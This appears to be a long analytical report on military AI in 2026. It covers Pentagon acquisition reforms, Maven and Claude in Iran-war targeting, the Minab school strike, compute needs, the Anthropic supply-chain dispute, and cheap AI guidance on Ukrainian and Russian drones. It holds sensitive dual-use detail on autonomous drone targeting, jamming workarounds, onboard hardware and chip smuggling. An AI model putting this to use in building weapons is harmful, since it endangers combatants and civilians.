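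The Pentagon's testing office lost nearly 74 percent of its staff and 80 percent of its budget under a May 2025 order. If its workload stayed the same, each remaining evaluator would have almost four times as much to do. The office mostly oversees tests that the services run, so the cuts are more likely to reduce scrutiny than to speed up fielding. AI could do some of the analysis, but the office would need people to check its work.

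Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 ordered every part of the Pentagon to become "AI-first" and called for reinventing how it works, not just adding AI to existing routines. Its most measurable goal is the thirty-day target for new commercial models. Meeting that target would make a lead in models more valuable in tools the Pentagon already runs, but new tools would still need data connections, training and doctrine.

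The Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs many of these tools, was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programs would continue uninterrupted. But *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website now names only two leaders. An anonymous source told Vincent that Maven's program director had left the post and that several other senior jobs were unfilled, vacancies that more chips wouldn't fill.

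The most ambitious change is still a plan. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would both buy drones and fight with them. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he is also introducing new career fields for soldiers who specialize in autonomous systems. Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity treats this kind of change as decisive, and established forces find it the hardest kind to make.

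An internal Pentagon memo of November 30 calls for a nominee to command the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7 and a first working capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress hasn't yet passed the legislation that the command needs. The project's leaders wrote that if Congress doesn't pass it, Hegseth could delegate powers he already has.

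It is too early to judge from GAO's average whether any of this works, because a reform from late 2025 can't shorten a program that started in 2014. Earlier attempts are discouraging, since a 2011 Army study found that half a century of acquisition reform had brought only minor improvements.

The reforms should affect cheap drones sooner, and deliveries of these have risen. The Pentagon delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones to Central Command in the first ten months of 2026, or about 130 a month, according to Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026). Replicator delivered hundreds over two years, or at most about 40 a month. But a war with Iran started in February, and it probably did as much as the reforms to speed up deliveries. This would fit Steckler's view that war clears political and bureaucratic barriers first.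 About 95 percent of the 25,000 systems in the headline were defenses against drones, and the Pentagon's statement gives no figures for targets hit or attacks stopped.

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, which buys small attack drones through competitions, has led to orders for about 30,000 drones and plans for 60,000 more. Its goal is more than 200,000 by 2027. Only 24 percent of the drones in the first round could fly 10 kilometers, but about half a year later, all 11 models in the second round's long-distance test flew 15 kilometers (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). The two rounds tested different groups of drones, which may explain some of the gain. Still, companies improved or replaced their products within months, which the traditional process rarely allows. Larger autonomous aircraft are on a slower schedule, and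 the Air Force doesn't expect to have 500 of its new drone wingmen until 2032 (DefenseScoop, *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032*, 2026).

After a weapon is ordered and delivered, units still need to learn how to fight with it. In October 2026, eight months after the LUCAS drone was first used in combat, the Army was still developing its ideas for using it against enemy ships and missiles, according to *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026).

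## AI targeting in the Iran war and the Pentagon's shortage of classified compute

The Maven Smart System was already in wide use when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, so the war tested an AI tool that had cleared most of the hurdles that slow other programs. American forces used it to help strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, and the Pentagon's AI chief then said that compute had become a bottleneck. His statement is some of the best evidence that compute limits the military's use of AI, but the usage he reported with it would require only a handful of chips.

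### From drone video to a targeting system

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Satellites made the problem worse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar's images alone would have taken about 31,000 analysts.

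Maven's developers had users test prototypes as they built them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists contrasts this with the usual approach, in which each office finishes its part before handing it to the next. After Google left the project, the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System puts intelligence from many sources on one map and can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version used by Central Command drew on 179 data sources.

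Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is roughly right, software without any AI that only put the data in one place could give analysts up to 33 times as much time for analysis.

Computer vision models trained to recognize particular objects first search satellite images and video for possible targets and draw a yellow box around each one. An analyst then confirms or rejects each label. Computer vision is an older and narrower kind of AI than the large language models that need frontier compute.

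Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they would bring Anthropic's language model Claude to classified networks. Users could then type questions in plain English, summarize documents and look for patterns among thousands of detections. Language models can also suggest courses of action and help officials decide which intelligence they may share with allies. Some of this description comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, which are better evidence of what the software can do than of how often people use it.

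A person still orders the strike. The user picks a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then chooses one, gives the order and watches the result on the same screen. Targets chosen in advance go through more checks. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinize, and that human reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The military also maintains that people make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

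Maven has spread quickly. A May 2024 contract provided for thousands of users at five commands (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*), and a year later there were more than 20,000. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, and linked the growth to the war (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But Palantir says the number of users had been doubling every six months. Starting from 20,000 in May 2025, that trend gives about 50,000 in January and 127,000 in September, so the war may not have sped up adoption.

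### Targets processed and targets struck

The most widely quoted measure of what AI added to targeting comes from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images. In Steckler's account, the process handled fewer than 100 targets a day before Maven, 1,000 with computer vision, and 5,000 once Claude was added. CSIS traces the tenfold and fivefold gains to one anonymous official, whom the journalist Katrina Manson interviewed for her book *Project Maven*.

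| Measure | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| Processed before computer vision | Under 100 |
| Processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Processed with computer vision and Claude | 5,000 |
| Struck on the first day of the war | More than 1,000 |
| Struck on average over 38 days | 342 |
| Struck on average after the first day | About 320 |

The official's figures come without a definition of processing, but it presumably means finding a target, checking what it is and matching it with a weapon. Analysts may process a target and reject it, or process it again after an attack to see whether it needs to be struck again. As a rough comparison, then, American forces struck about 7 percent as many targets a day as they could supposedly process.

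Computer vision alone could have handled about three times the average number of strikes, so the average doesn't depend on Claude. Claude could have mattered more on the first day, when the number of strikes passed 1,000. But many of that day's targets probably came from lists that analysts had compiled before the war, so even the first day is weak evidence that Claude made a difference. Claude could also have helped against a mobile launcher that would drive away in twenty minutes, where the speed of each decision matters more than the daily total. Maven may have greatly reduced the staff needed, as in the Army's earlier exercises, without raising the number of strikes.

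Something other than processing probably limited the bombing after the first day, perhaps aircraft, munitions or a shortage of targets worth hitting. The Pentagon's spending requests suggest that munitions were at least a serious concern. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in June for $21 billion to replenish them. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $1.8 billion for 685 Tomahawk cruise missiles, or about $2.6 million each. If every target took one Tomahawk, 685 would last two days at the wartime average number of targets per day. Most targets were probably hit with cheaper bombs, but those need planes, crews and fuel to deliver them.

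Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, asked in September whether its supply chains could sustain such a campaign for months or years. He said the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI but didn't understand its data well enough to connect logistics back to the suppliers. AI could help with that planning, but forecasting a missile shortage more accurately would not by itself increase the supply of missiles.

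Steckler writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the air strikes but brought the United States no strategic success. He compares the 13,000 targets with the bomb counts of the Vietnam War, a notoriously poor measure of progress. This is one analyst's judgment from August 2026, and the war's results may look different later. Bombing may also have been the wrong way to achieve the government's aims, in which case even perfect targeting software would have failed. Either way, a fiftyfold gain in processing targets adds little military power if it doesn't bring a force closer to its objectives.

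### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The strike killed at least 175 people, most of them children, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), while Albergotti gives the toll as more than 150. The building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door. The New York Times (2026), citing people briefed on the military's preliminary investigation, reported that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

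Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the strike on the school on the people who compiled and reviewed the target list, not on AI, as many people initially suspected. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in public sources. Computer vision could have compared old and new images, but reviewers normally request that only if they notice something odd, and it isn't clear whether anyone did. AI was mostly meant for finding unknown or moving targets, and this one was fixed and already on the list.

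Later reporting makes a simple oversight less likely. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The Pentagon's target-development software displayed such warnings. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the investigation's findings, so the public account still depends largely on anonymous sources. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that the use of old data shows the military failed to take all feasible precautions.

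A frontier model might well have found the school if someone had asked it to check the address. But according to CNN's sources, software had already produced a warning and people went ahead anyway. A better model can't prevent that unless commanders are required to act on its findings.

As in the Air Force's planning trials, faster software gives people more to check. If reviewers had an hour for each of 1,000 targets and AI raised the list to 5,000, the same staff would have 12 minutes for each. The force would have to hire more reviewers, automate the review or accept more mistakes. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warned in Albergotti's article that commanders might rely too much on the machine and cut human review short.

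There is little evidence that AI targeting protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept, examined early uses of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the technology arrived, and it found no evidence that AI had reduced that harm. The rise alone doesn't show that AI caused the harm, because other things, such as the number of strikes or the rules for approving them, could also have changed.

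### How many chips did the war need?

In May 2026 Stanley told a conference that compute was a bottleneck. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that he worried less about the adversary than about keeping up with the troops' demand for AI. Network use had quadrupled during the war, and AI agents had processed 894 million tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word.

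There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the average rate was

894,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 10,350 tokens a second.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published figures in early 2025 that allow a rough conversion into chips. It was serving a model with 671 billion parameters on servers that each held eight Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. One server wrote about 14,800 tokens a second, or 1,850 per chip. The Pentagon's agents would then have needed

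10,350 / 1,850 ≈ 5.6 chips.

A single server could have done the work.

The true number of chips could be lower than this estimate, because agents read much more text than they write, and reading takes less computing per token. It could also be higher, because demand has peaks, separate classified networks each need their own machines and spares, and a newer model may need more computing. But even if the Pentagon's servers were a hundred times less efficient than DeepSeek's, the job would have taken only about 560 chips, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI uses.

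The tokens cost very little compared with the weapons. Attributing all 894 million of the agents' tokens to the 342 targets struck gives 2.6 million tokens per target. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, that is $26 per target, about a hundred-thousandth of the price of a Tomahawk.

However, the 894 million tokens measure use, which understates demand if people had to wait for answers or couldn't get access. The figure also covers only AI agents and presumably leaves out computer vision and any training of new models. Spread across 100,000 users, it comes to about 9,000 tokens each per day, roughly the length of a long magazine article. A single agent working all day can use millions.

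Future demand could be far larger. If each of those 100,000 users had agents writing 10 million tokens a day, they would need about 6,250 chips by the same conversion. At 100 million tokens a day they would need 62,500, which is the scale of a frontier cluster. Compute would then start to limit the Pentagon, although users would also need enough trustworthy data and authority to give their agents that much useful work.

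Stanley's wording fits an expected shortage better than one that had already stopped operations. He said he lost sleep over making sure troops would never run out of compute, and he gave no example of a strike or plan that failed for lack of it. He also had a reason to stress the problem, since the Pentagon was asking Congress for a lot of money to fix it.

### Chips or accredited rooms?

Mazol said in September that the Pentagon specifically needs "secure compute" and can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data center. Chips can be used for such work only in a building that meets the rules for secret material and on a network that officials have approved. Stanley also listed security approvals and computing capacity among the roadblocks he was trying to remove.

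The Pentagon plans to address the shortage through a program called AI Arsenal. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request for $29.5 billion to build data centers accredited for the most sensitive intelligence and fill them with chips. The Department of War's mandatory budget request lists $46.0 billion under sovereign AI infrastructure. The two figures may overlap, so they shouldn't be added. Even at $100,000 per installed chip, a deliberately high assumption that includes each chip's share of the building, $29.5 billion would buy 295,000 chips. That is far more than the military needed to process its wartime tokens, so the Pentagon must be planning for much heavier use or for training its own models.

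According to the budget request, the shortage also comes from the way the Pentagon bought its existing chips, in separate clusters that don't connect with one another. A force can own enough chips in total and still be short of them on the network where it needs them. For example, if ten networks each need 20 chips, but never at the same time, one shared pool of 20 would be enough, while separate clusters would need 200 in total. The Pentagon can't pool everything, because secret networks exist partly to keep information apart, but sharing chips where possible would make up for some of the shortage.

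The shortage is therefore partly of chips but mostly of accredited capacity. American companies could easily supply a few thousand chips, but secure buildings, approvals, staff with security clearances and money are harder to find quickly. The geospatial agency was already asking for more money for AI computing in March 2025 (Albon, 2025, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*), and the Pentagon was still seeking funds for AI Arsenal eighteen months later.

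Lackey writes that the fighting in Iran had drained the accounts that pay for training, maintenance and most of the Pentagon's AI software. The White House's emergency request contained no dedicated funding for AI software, and senior Republicans had played down the chances of a separate bill meant to supply $350 billion for defense. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to the military and would gain from the spending he recommends.

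Placing compute near the fighting also exposes it to attack. Mazol wants it in the main theaters of war and in containers that can travel with troops. In early March 2026, DefenseScoop reported that drones had hit three Amazon cloud facilities, probably the first confirmed combat damage to a large American-run data center. A server in Texas is safer, but a unit can use it only while its communications work.

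### Replacing Anthropic's models

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Claude ran Maven's language features when the war began. Anthropic and the Pentagon had broken with each other by then, and their dispute forced the Pentagon to change suppliers during the war. That change is a rough test of how much one company's model matters.

Anthropic's contract ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the court's opinion, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth formally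 declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave everyone at most 180 days to remove it.

The Pentagon says the armed forces must be able to use their software for anything the law allows. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said that one private company shouldn't set the military's rules. Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for disagreeing. Its lawyer told the judges that if the model didn't meet the Pentagon's needs, officials could simply have declined to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

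In late August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's record justifying its actions "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic was considering its options, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

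Meanwhile the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, from SpaceX's AI division, far faster than either.

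If Michael is right, no single supplier's model was essential, even in wartime. But he was defending his own department's decision, and he gave no measurements of accuracy or speed before and after the change. The comparison may also favor the replacements, because the Pentagon had little reason to install newer versions of Claude after banning it. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) still called it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. It cites reports that the military was struggling to remove Claude, but at least two of them date from March.

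The switch is also weak evidence on whether frontier compute matters, since the replacements came from companies with enormous clusters of their own. A better test would have replaced Claude with an older open-weight model and counted the errors. The episode does show that frontier suppliers are close substitutes, so a military that can buy from several of them loses little when one leaves.

Changing models was slow, though. On September 10, 188 days after the removal order, a tenth of the work still ran on Anthropic's models. Those 188 days are twice Raschka's estimate of closed models' lead over open-weight ones. Michael explained in the spring that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor and that classified systems take much more work to connect to than a public cloud. The next change should be faster because several models are already connected, and the Pentagon can meet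 its thirty-day target for new models only if it is.

Replacing Palantir would probably be much harder. It owns the Maven platform, which the government helped pay for, and licenses it to the armed forces, according to Toh and Mullins. The platform holds the data connections, and more than 100,000 people have learned its routines. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. This supports the adoption answer, because the system around the model was the scarce part.

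### Chatbots for three million people

Most military staff never use Maven. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. Officials had also planned to add Claude, but the dispute ended those plans. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, with approval for sensitive but unclassified information. The ChatGPT service is for paperwork such as planning documents, logistics and travel forms.

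Some users are enthusiastic. One official told Vincent that he requires staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to him, partly to make them learn. Another official pays for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes with it gets as much done as four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections to other software. Other programs can't call the model, it can't work inside an email inbox, and the official couldn't build agents with it.

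The twelvefold difference between four hours and 20 minutes is one anonymous person's impression. Part of it may come from Claude being a better model, since Claude isn't available on GenAI.mil. But nearly all of the official's complaints are about integration, and Gemini and ChatGPT, which GenAI.mil does offer, are also frontier models. Access may also vary between users, since in July the GenAI.mil task force was teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents.

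## Small AI models on drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the AI that steers most weapons runs on a processor that costs a few hundred dollars or less, on a drone that may fly only once. It can't rely on a distant data center because the enemy jams the drone's radio link. Drones account for about 95 percent of battlefield strikes, according to former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026). This war is a hard case for the view that frontier compute decides military power.

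### What the AI does

Most strikes come from first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target by watching video from the drone's camera. Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 meters, so the pilot often loses contact with the drone just before impact. With a guidance module, the pilot can mark the target from outside the jammed area and the software steers the rest of the way. At 100 kilometers an hour, a drone crosses 300 meters in about 11 seconds, so the software has to steer for only that long.

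Such guidance takes very little computing. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a Ukrainian system that kept a patch of pixels in the center of the picture without sophisticated machine learning. He said its developer was essentially "a guy in his garage". Guidance also makes up for slow video, which can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. In that time a truck going 80 kilometers an hour moves 44 to 67 meters.

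Target recognition is harder because the software must find a tank or a soldier before anyone has marked it. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, the software's range in combat had grown from 300 meters to about a kilometer.

Drones can navigate without GPS by comparing what their cameras see with stored images of the ground. This method is older than modern AI, and American Tomahawk cruise missiles used it in the 1980s. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation from November 2026, reports that Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile does this with a 25-megahertz Intel 386 processor in a unit weighing about 20 kilograms. Russia's newer Susanin module needs only a board the size of a credit card. The method suits drones that fly high because satellite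 images show the ground from above. There is no similar library of images for FPV drones flying at treetop height.

### Why the models stay small

| Job | Typical hardware | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate without GPS | Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent | $100 |
| Steer to a target the pilot has marked | Guidance module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law | $50–100 in early 2025, $300 in 2026 |
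| Find and classify targets | Nvidia Jetson Orin | A few hundred dollars |

The two prices for The Fourth Law's module come from different reports and may describe different versions.

Recognition needs the Jetson because a Raspberry Pi 4 is too slow. A common type of object detector has about 11 million parameters and needs around 30 billion operations to process one picture. A Raspberry Pi 4 performs roughly 10 billion a second, so each picture takes about three seconds, during which the drone flies more than 80 meters. A Jetson can process many pictures a second.

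Gupta and Reddie (2026) estimate in *The LLM Mirage* that the AI models on Ukraine's drones are about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models, and that Nvidia's Jetson Orin module has about one-fourteenth the computing power of its H200 data-center chip. That ratio matches the largest Orin module, and the cheaper ones on expendable drones are weaker.

Weight and power rule out anything much bigger. A data-center chip draws roughly as much power as a small quadcopter's motors, so the drone would need a heavier battery, which the motors would also have to lift. Even a small language model, with 8 billion parameters, would fill the Orin Nano's memory. Systems that combine images with language-based reasoning could in principle tell a burned-out tank from a working one, but Steckler reports that they are still mostly confined to simulations and demonstrations.

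### How much guidance helps

The best-known figure for the effect of AI on drones comes from the CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that successfully engage their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

This estimate rests on agreement among interviewees at several Ukrainian military organizations and companies, and some of those companies sell the modules. Nobody ran a trial with comparable pilots, targets and jamming. The higher figure also counts hits within what operators call a reasonable radius, so the drone will probably strike the tank, but not necessarily where the armor is thin. The estimate is almost two years old, and jammers and drones in this war change every few months.

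Even so, the modules are probably worth buying. The expected number of drones needed per hit is one divided by the success rate, so the modules would reduce it from between five and ten to about 1.3. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $300, an ordinary pilot who succeeds 15 percent of the time spends $3,333 per hit without the module and $1,067 with it, assuming it raises the rate to 75 percent. The module would pay for itself at any success rate above 24 percent, even if 75 percent is a large overestimate.

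The gain is much smaller for the best pilots. CSIS reports that highly skilled operators succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. At a 40 percent success rate, they spend $1,250 per hit, so the module saves them only about 15 percent.

On drones in Ukraine, AI mostly replaces skill. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in between 30 minutes and a day, while an ordinary FPV pilot needs roughly three months of training. The compute argument predicts this kind of substitution, but it is happening with a model of a few million parameters, which weakens the case that a frontier model is needed.

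Fiber-optic cable is a low-tech alternative to AI for overcoming jamming. A growing number of drones trail a cable back to the pilot, and jammers can't block the signal it carries.

### What sets the pace

Ukraine can train its AI models on combat video that others lack. A volunteer team, now called Avengers and part of the Defense Ministry, began labeling footage in 2022, at first from roadside cameras. Those pictures became much less useful when the Russians withdrew from northern Ukraine, and the team had to start again with drone video. It wrote labeling rules that cover details such as resolution and season, and built a separate test set that includes tanks in bushes or under anti-drone nets. Approved companies can train their models on parts of the data without taking the footage away.

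Several small models, each for one type of camera or drone, were much more accurate than a single large one. They go out of date quickly, though. When a new type of drone appears, the developers of Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain their software.

Ukraine does ration compute in one place. Its system for analyzing recorded drone video applies AI only to the hardest footage, because the analysis uses so much computing power. Such rationing would favor the compute answer, but the amount of compute involved is probably modest. Running the 30-billion-operation detector on 1,000 live feeds at 30 pictures a second would take 9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or a little over two H100s at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier. A model that needs a hundred times as many operations would take about 225 H100s.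 A defense ministry could buy or rent that many, and a frontier cluster is far larger.

Production is a bigger problem. According to Steckler, Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, or 3.3 million a year. Adding a $300 module to each would cost about $1 billion a year. In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI, half a percent of that year's output. By 2026 many FPV drones had some AI, though Steckler says pilot skill still limited how well most of them performed.

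Both sides also depend on cheap Chinese parts, although China has banned sales of key drone components to Ukraine. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States, where weapons can't use Chinese components, is "literally 100 times more expensive". An effective Chinese embargo on motors and batteries would probably hurt either army more than losing its AI processors.

Ukraine approves new designs quickly. It cleared 140 drone systems and 33 ground robots for use in the first nine months of 2024, or one every day and a half, though this count doesn't measure how long each design waited. Fitting one company's recognition kit to a new drone took several weeks to a month, much faster than the Pentagon's programs. Tom's Hardware quotes a Ukrainian general, Klochkov, who blamed procurement rounds for slowing tests and deliveries.

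### Full autonomy and swarms in late 2026

The Institute for the Study of War titled its June 2025 survey *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. Until recently, armies used machine vision at scale only after a person had chosen the target.

The Russian drones that attacked a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, killing three civilians, appear to have chosen their own targets. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian investigators think so. The drones, a cheap Russian type called Molniya, had cameras but no antennas, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Each of the wrecks that reporters saw held a Jetson Orin module. The one from the Zaporizhzhia drone wasn't encrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and the code that listed what it should attack.

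This is fairly strong evidence, though it comes from one side in the war, and the Times article doesn't show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. The drone didn't work well. Its operators sent it toward the gas station, and its software was trained to recognize propane tanks, but it failed to get around a building and missed the tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

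Ukraine may have done something similar earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The manufacturer said this was only a test and the system never went into use, according to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026). Fedorov has said Ukraine is testing drones that independently select targets in Crimea.

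By December 2026 Russia was using such guidance against Kyiv. It sent roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at the city in daylight within 48 hours. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, cites an analyst who thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate its software. This is an inference from the daylight timing, which makes the drones easier to shoot down but gives their cameras a better view.

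Jamming no longer stops these drones, but it can make them more dangerous to bystanders. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, said that a jammed drone's standard program keeps looking for a target as long as it has fuel, while another version strikes wherever the drone happens to be (*Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report). He also said that the missiles that work against these drones are all imported (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). A year earlier, the founder of The Fourth Law told the BBC that there could be thousands of fully autonomous interceptor drones by the end of 2026.

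Swarms, in which drones share information and divide up the work, are further off. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated", and existing systems still need at least one pilot. The Zaporizhzhia drones flew in a group but transmitted nothing, so they couldn't coordinate by radio and weren't a swarm in this sense. Ground robots are also behind aerial drones. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) describes a December test of AI navigation on a ground robot as the first combat mission of its kind in the world.

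### Russia's processors

Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson in Russia, and the United States has effectively banned exports of advanced chips there since 2022, but the modules keep turning up in Russian drones. TechSpot reports that smugglers relabel them as consumer gadgets and send small parcels through shell companies in Hong Kong, China, Singapore and Turkey. Modules small enough to mail are very hard to keep out of a country. American investigators estimated that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia this way in 2023. At $400 each, that would be 42,500 Jetsons, more than four times the number of AI drones Ukraine ordered in 2024. The real number was certainly lower, since some of the money went on other chips and smugglers charge extra.

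Russia has little frontier compute, yet Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that it had overtaken Ukraine in the use of AI drones, according to Gwara Media (2026). He is one expert, and he has reason to warn Ukrainians about Russia's progress.

Russia's lead may come partly from accepting more mistakes. AIN argues that drones can already attack without an operator using existing hardware and software, and that large numbers of cheap drones would make up for a 25 percent error rate. If errors are independent, three drones that each succeed 75 percent of the time have a 98 percent chance of at least one hit. But if the errors are attacks on the wrong target, there would be about 25 such attacks for every 100 drones launched.

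In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, firing at 75 percent confidence makes sense only if the harm from hitting the wrong target is at most three times the benefit of hitting the right one. An army that cares more about civilians needs better software, or a person in the loop, before it can field the same drone. Better AI could therefore matter more to Ukraine than to Russia.

### Does frontier compute matter indirectly?

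A defender of the compute argument can reply that a drone with a cheap chip could still depend on large clusters of expensive chips to develop its model. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation, or use large computers to generate artificial training images.

Small models are derived from larger ones. Ukraine retrained publicly available AI models on its own combat data, according to Breaking Defense (2025). But training a small model takes very little compute by frontier standards. Training the 11-million-parameter detector on a million pictures would take about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, assuming 100 passes through the data and three times as many operations per picture as in ordinary use. One H100 could do that in a little over six hours. Training Grok 4 took around 50 million times as many operations.

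Using a large model as the teacher adds little compute. If it wrote 500 tokens of description for each of a million video frames, one chip would need about three days at the speed DeepSeek reported for its own model, plus the time to process the images. Training the teacher takes much more compute, but anyone can download a capable one. A lead of several months in closed models would help only if the newest teacher produced much better small models than the best open-weight teacher.

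Using a large general model to train the small ones on drones seems unlikely to improve them much at present. Detectors do much worse on small devices than in the laboratory, which suggests that chip size limits them more than the quality of their training. A general model may also be poor at interpreting grainy thermal video, though newer ones could well be better at it than those Ukraine had when it settled on small models.

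Simulated data has more promise. Scharre said in 2024 that the self-driving car company Waymo had driven over 10 million miles without a driver and 20 billion in simulation. Simulated images could show a rare vehicle in snow, smoke or a new camouflage net before anyone had filmed it. They would still miss tricks the enemy hadn't yet invented. Extra data can also cause new mistakes, and Steckler describes how training self-driving cars on crash data made them swerve so violently that they caused more crashes.

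Countries at peace have more to gain from simulation than Ukraine does, since they have no front line to film. The United States and China each have very little video of the other's equipment in combat. Some targets are easy to photograph in peacetime, though. Gupta and Reddie cite a Chinese dataset called Zhousidun, made to train a detector for the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Camouflaged launchers and trucks are harder to photograph, so simulation might make a real difference for them.

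The indirect route would also become more important if drones carried much bigger processors. A model with billions of parameters could retain more of a frontier teacher model's abilities, such as recognizing an ambulance or a vehicle that is already destroyed. The chips would have to become light enough for drones to carry and cheap enough to lose by the thousands every day.

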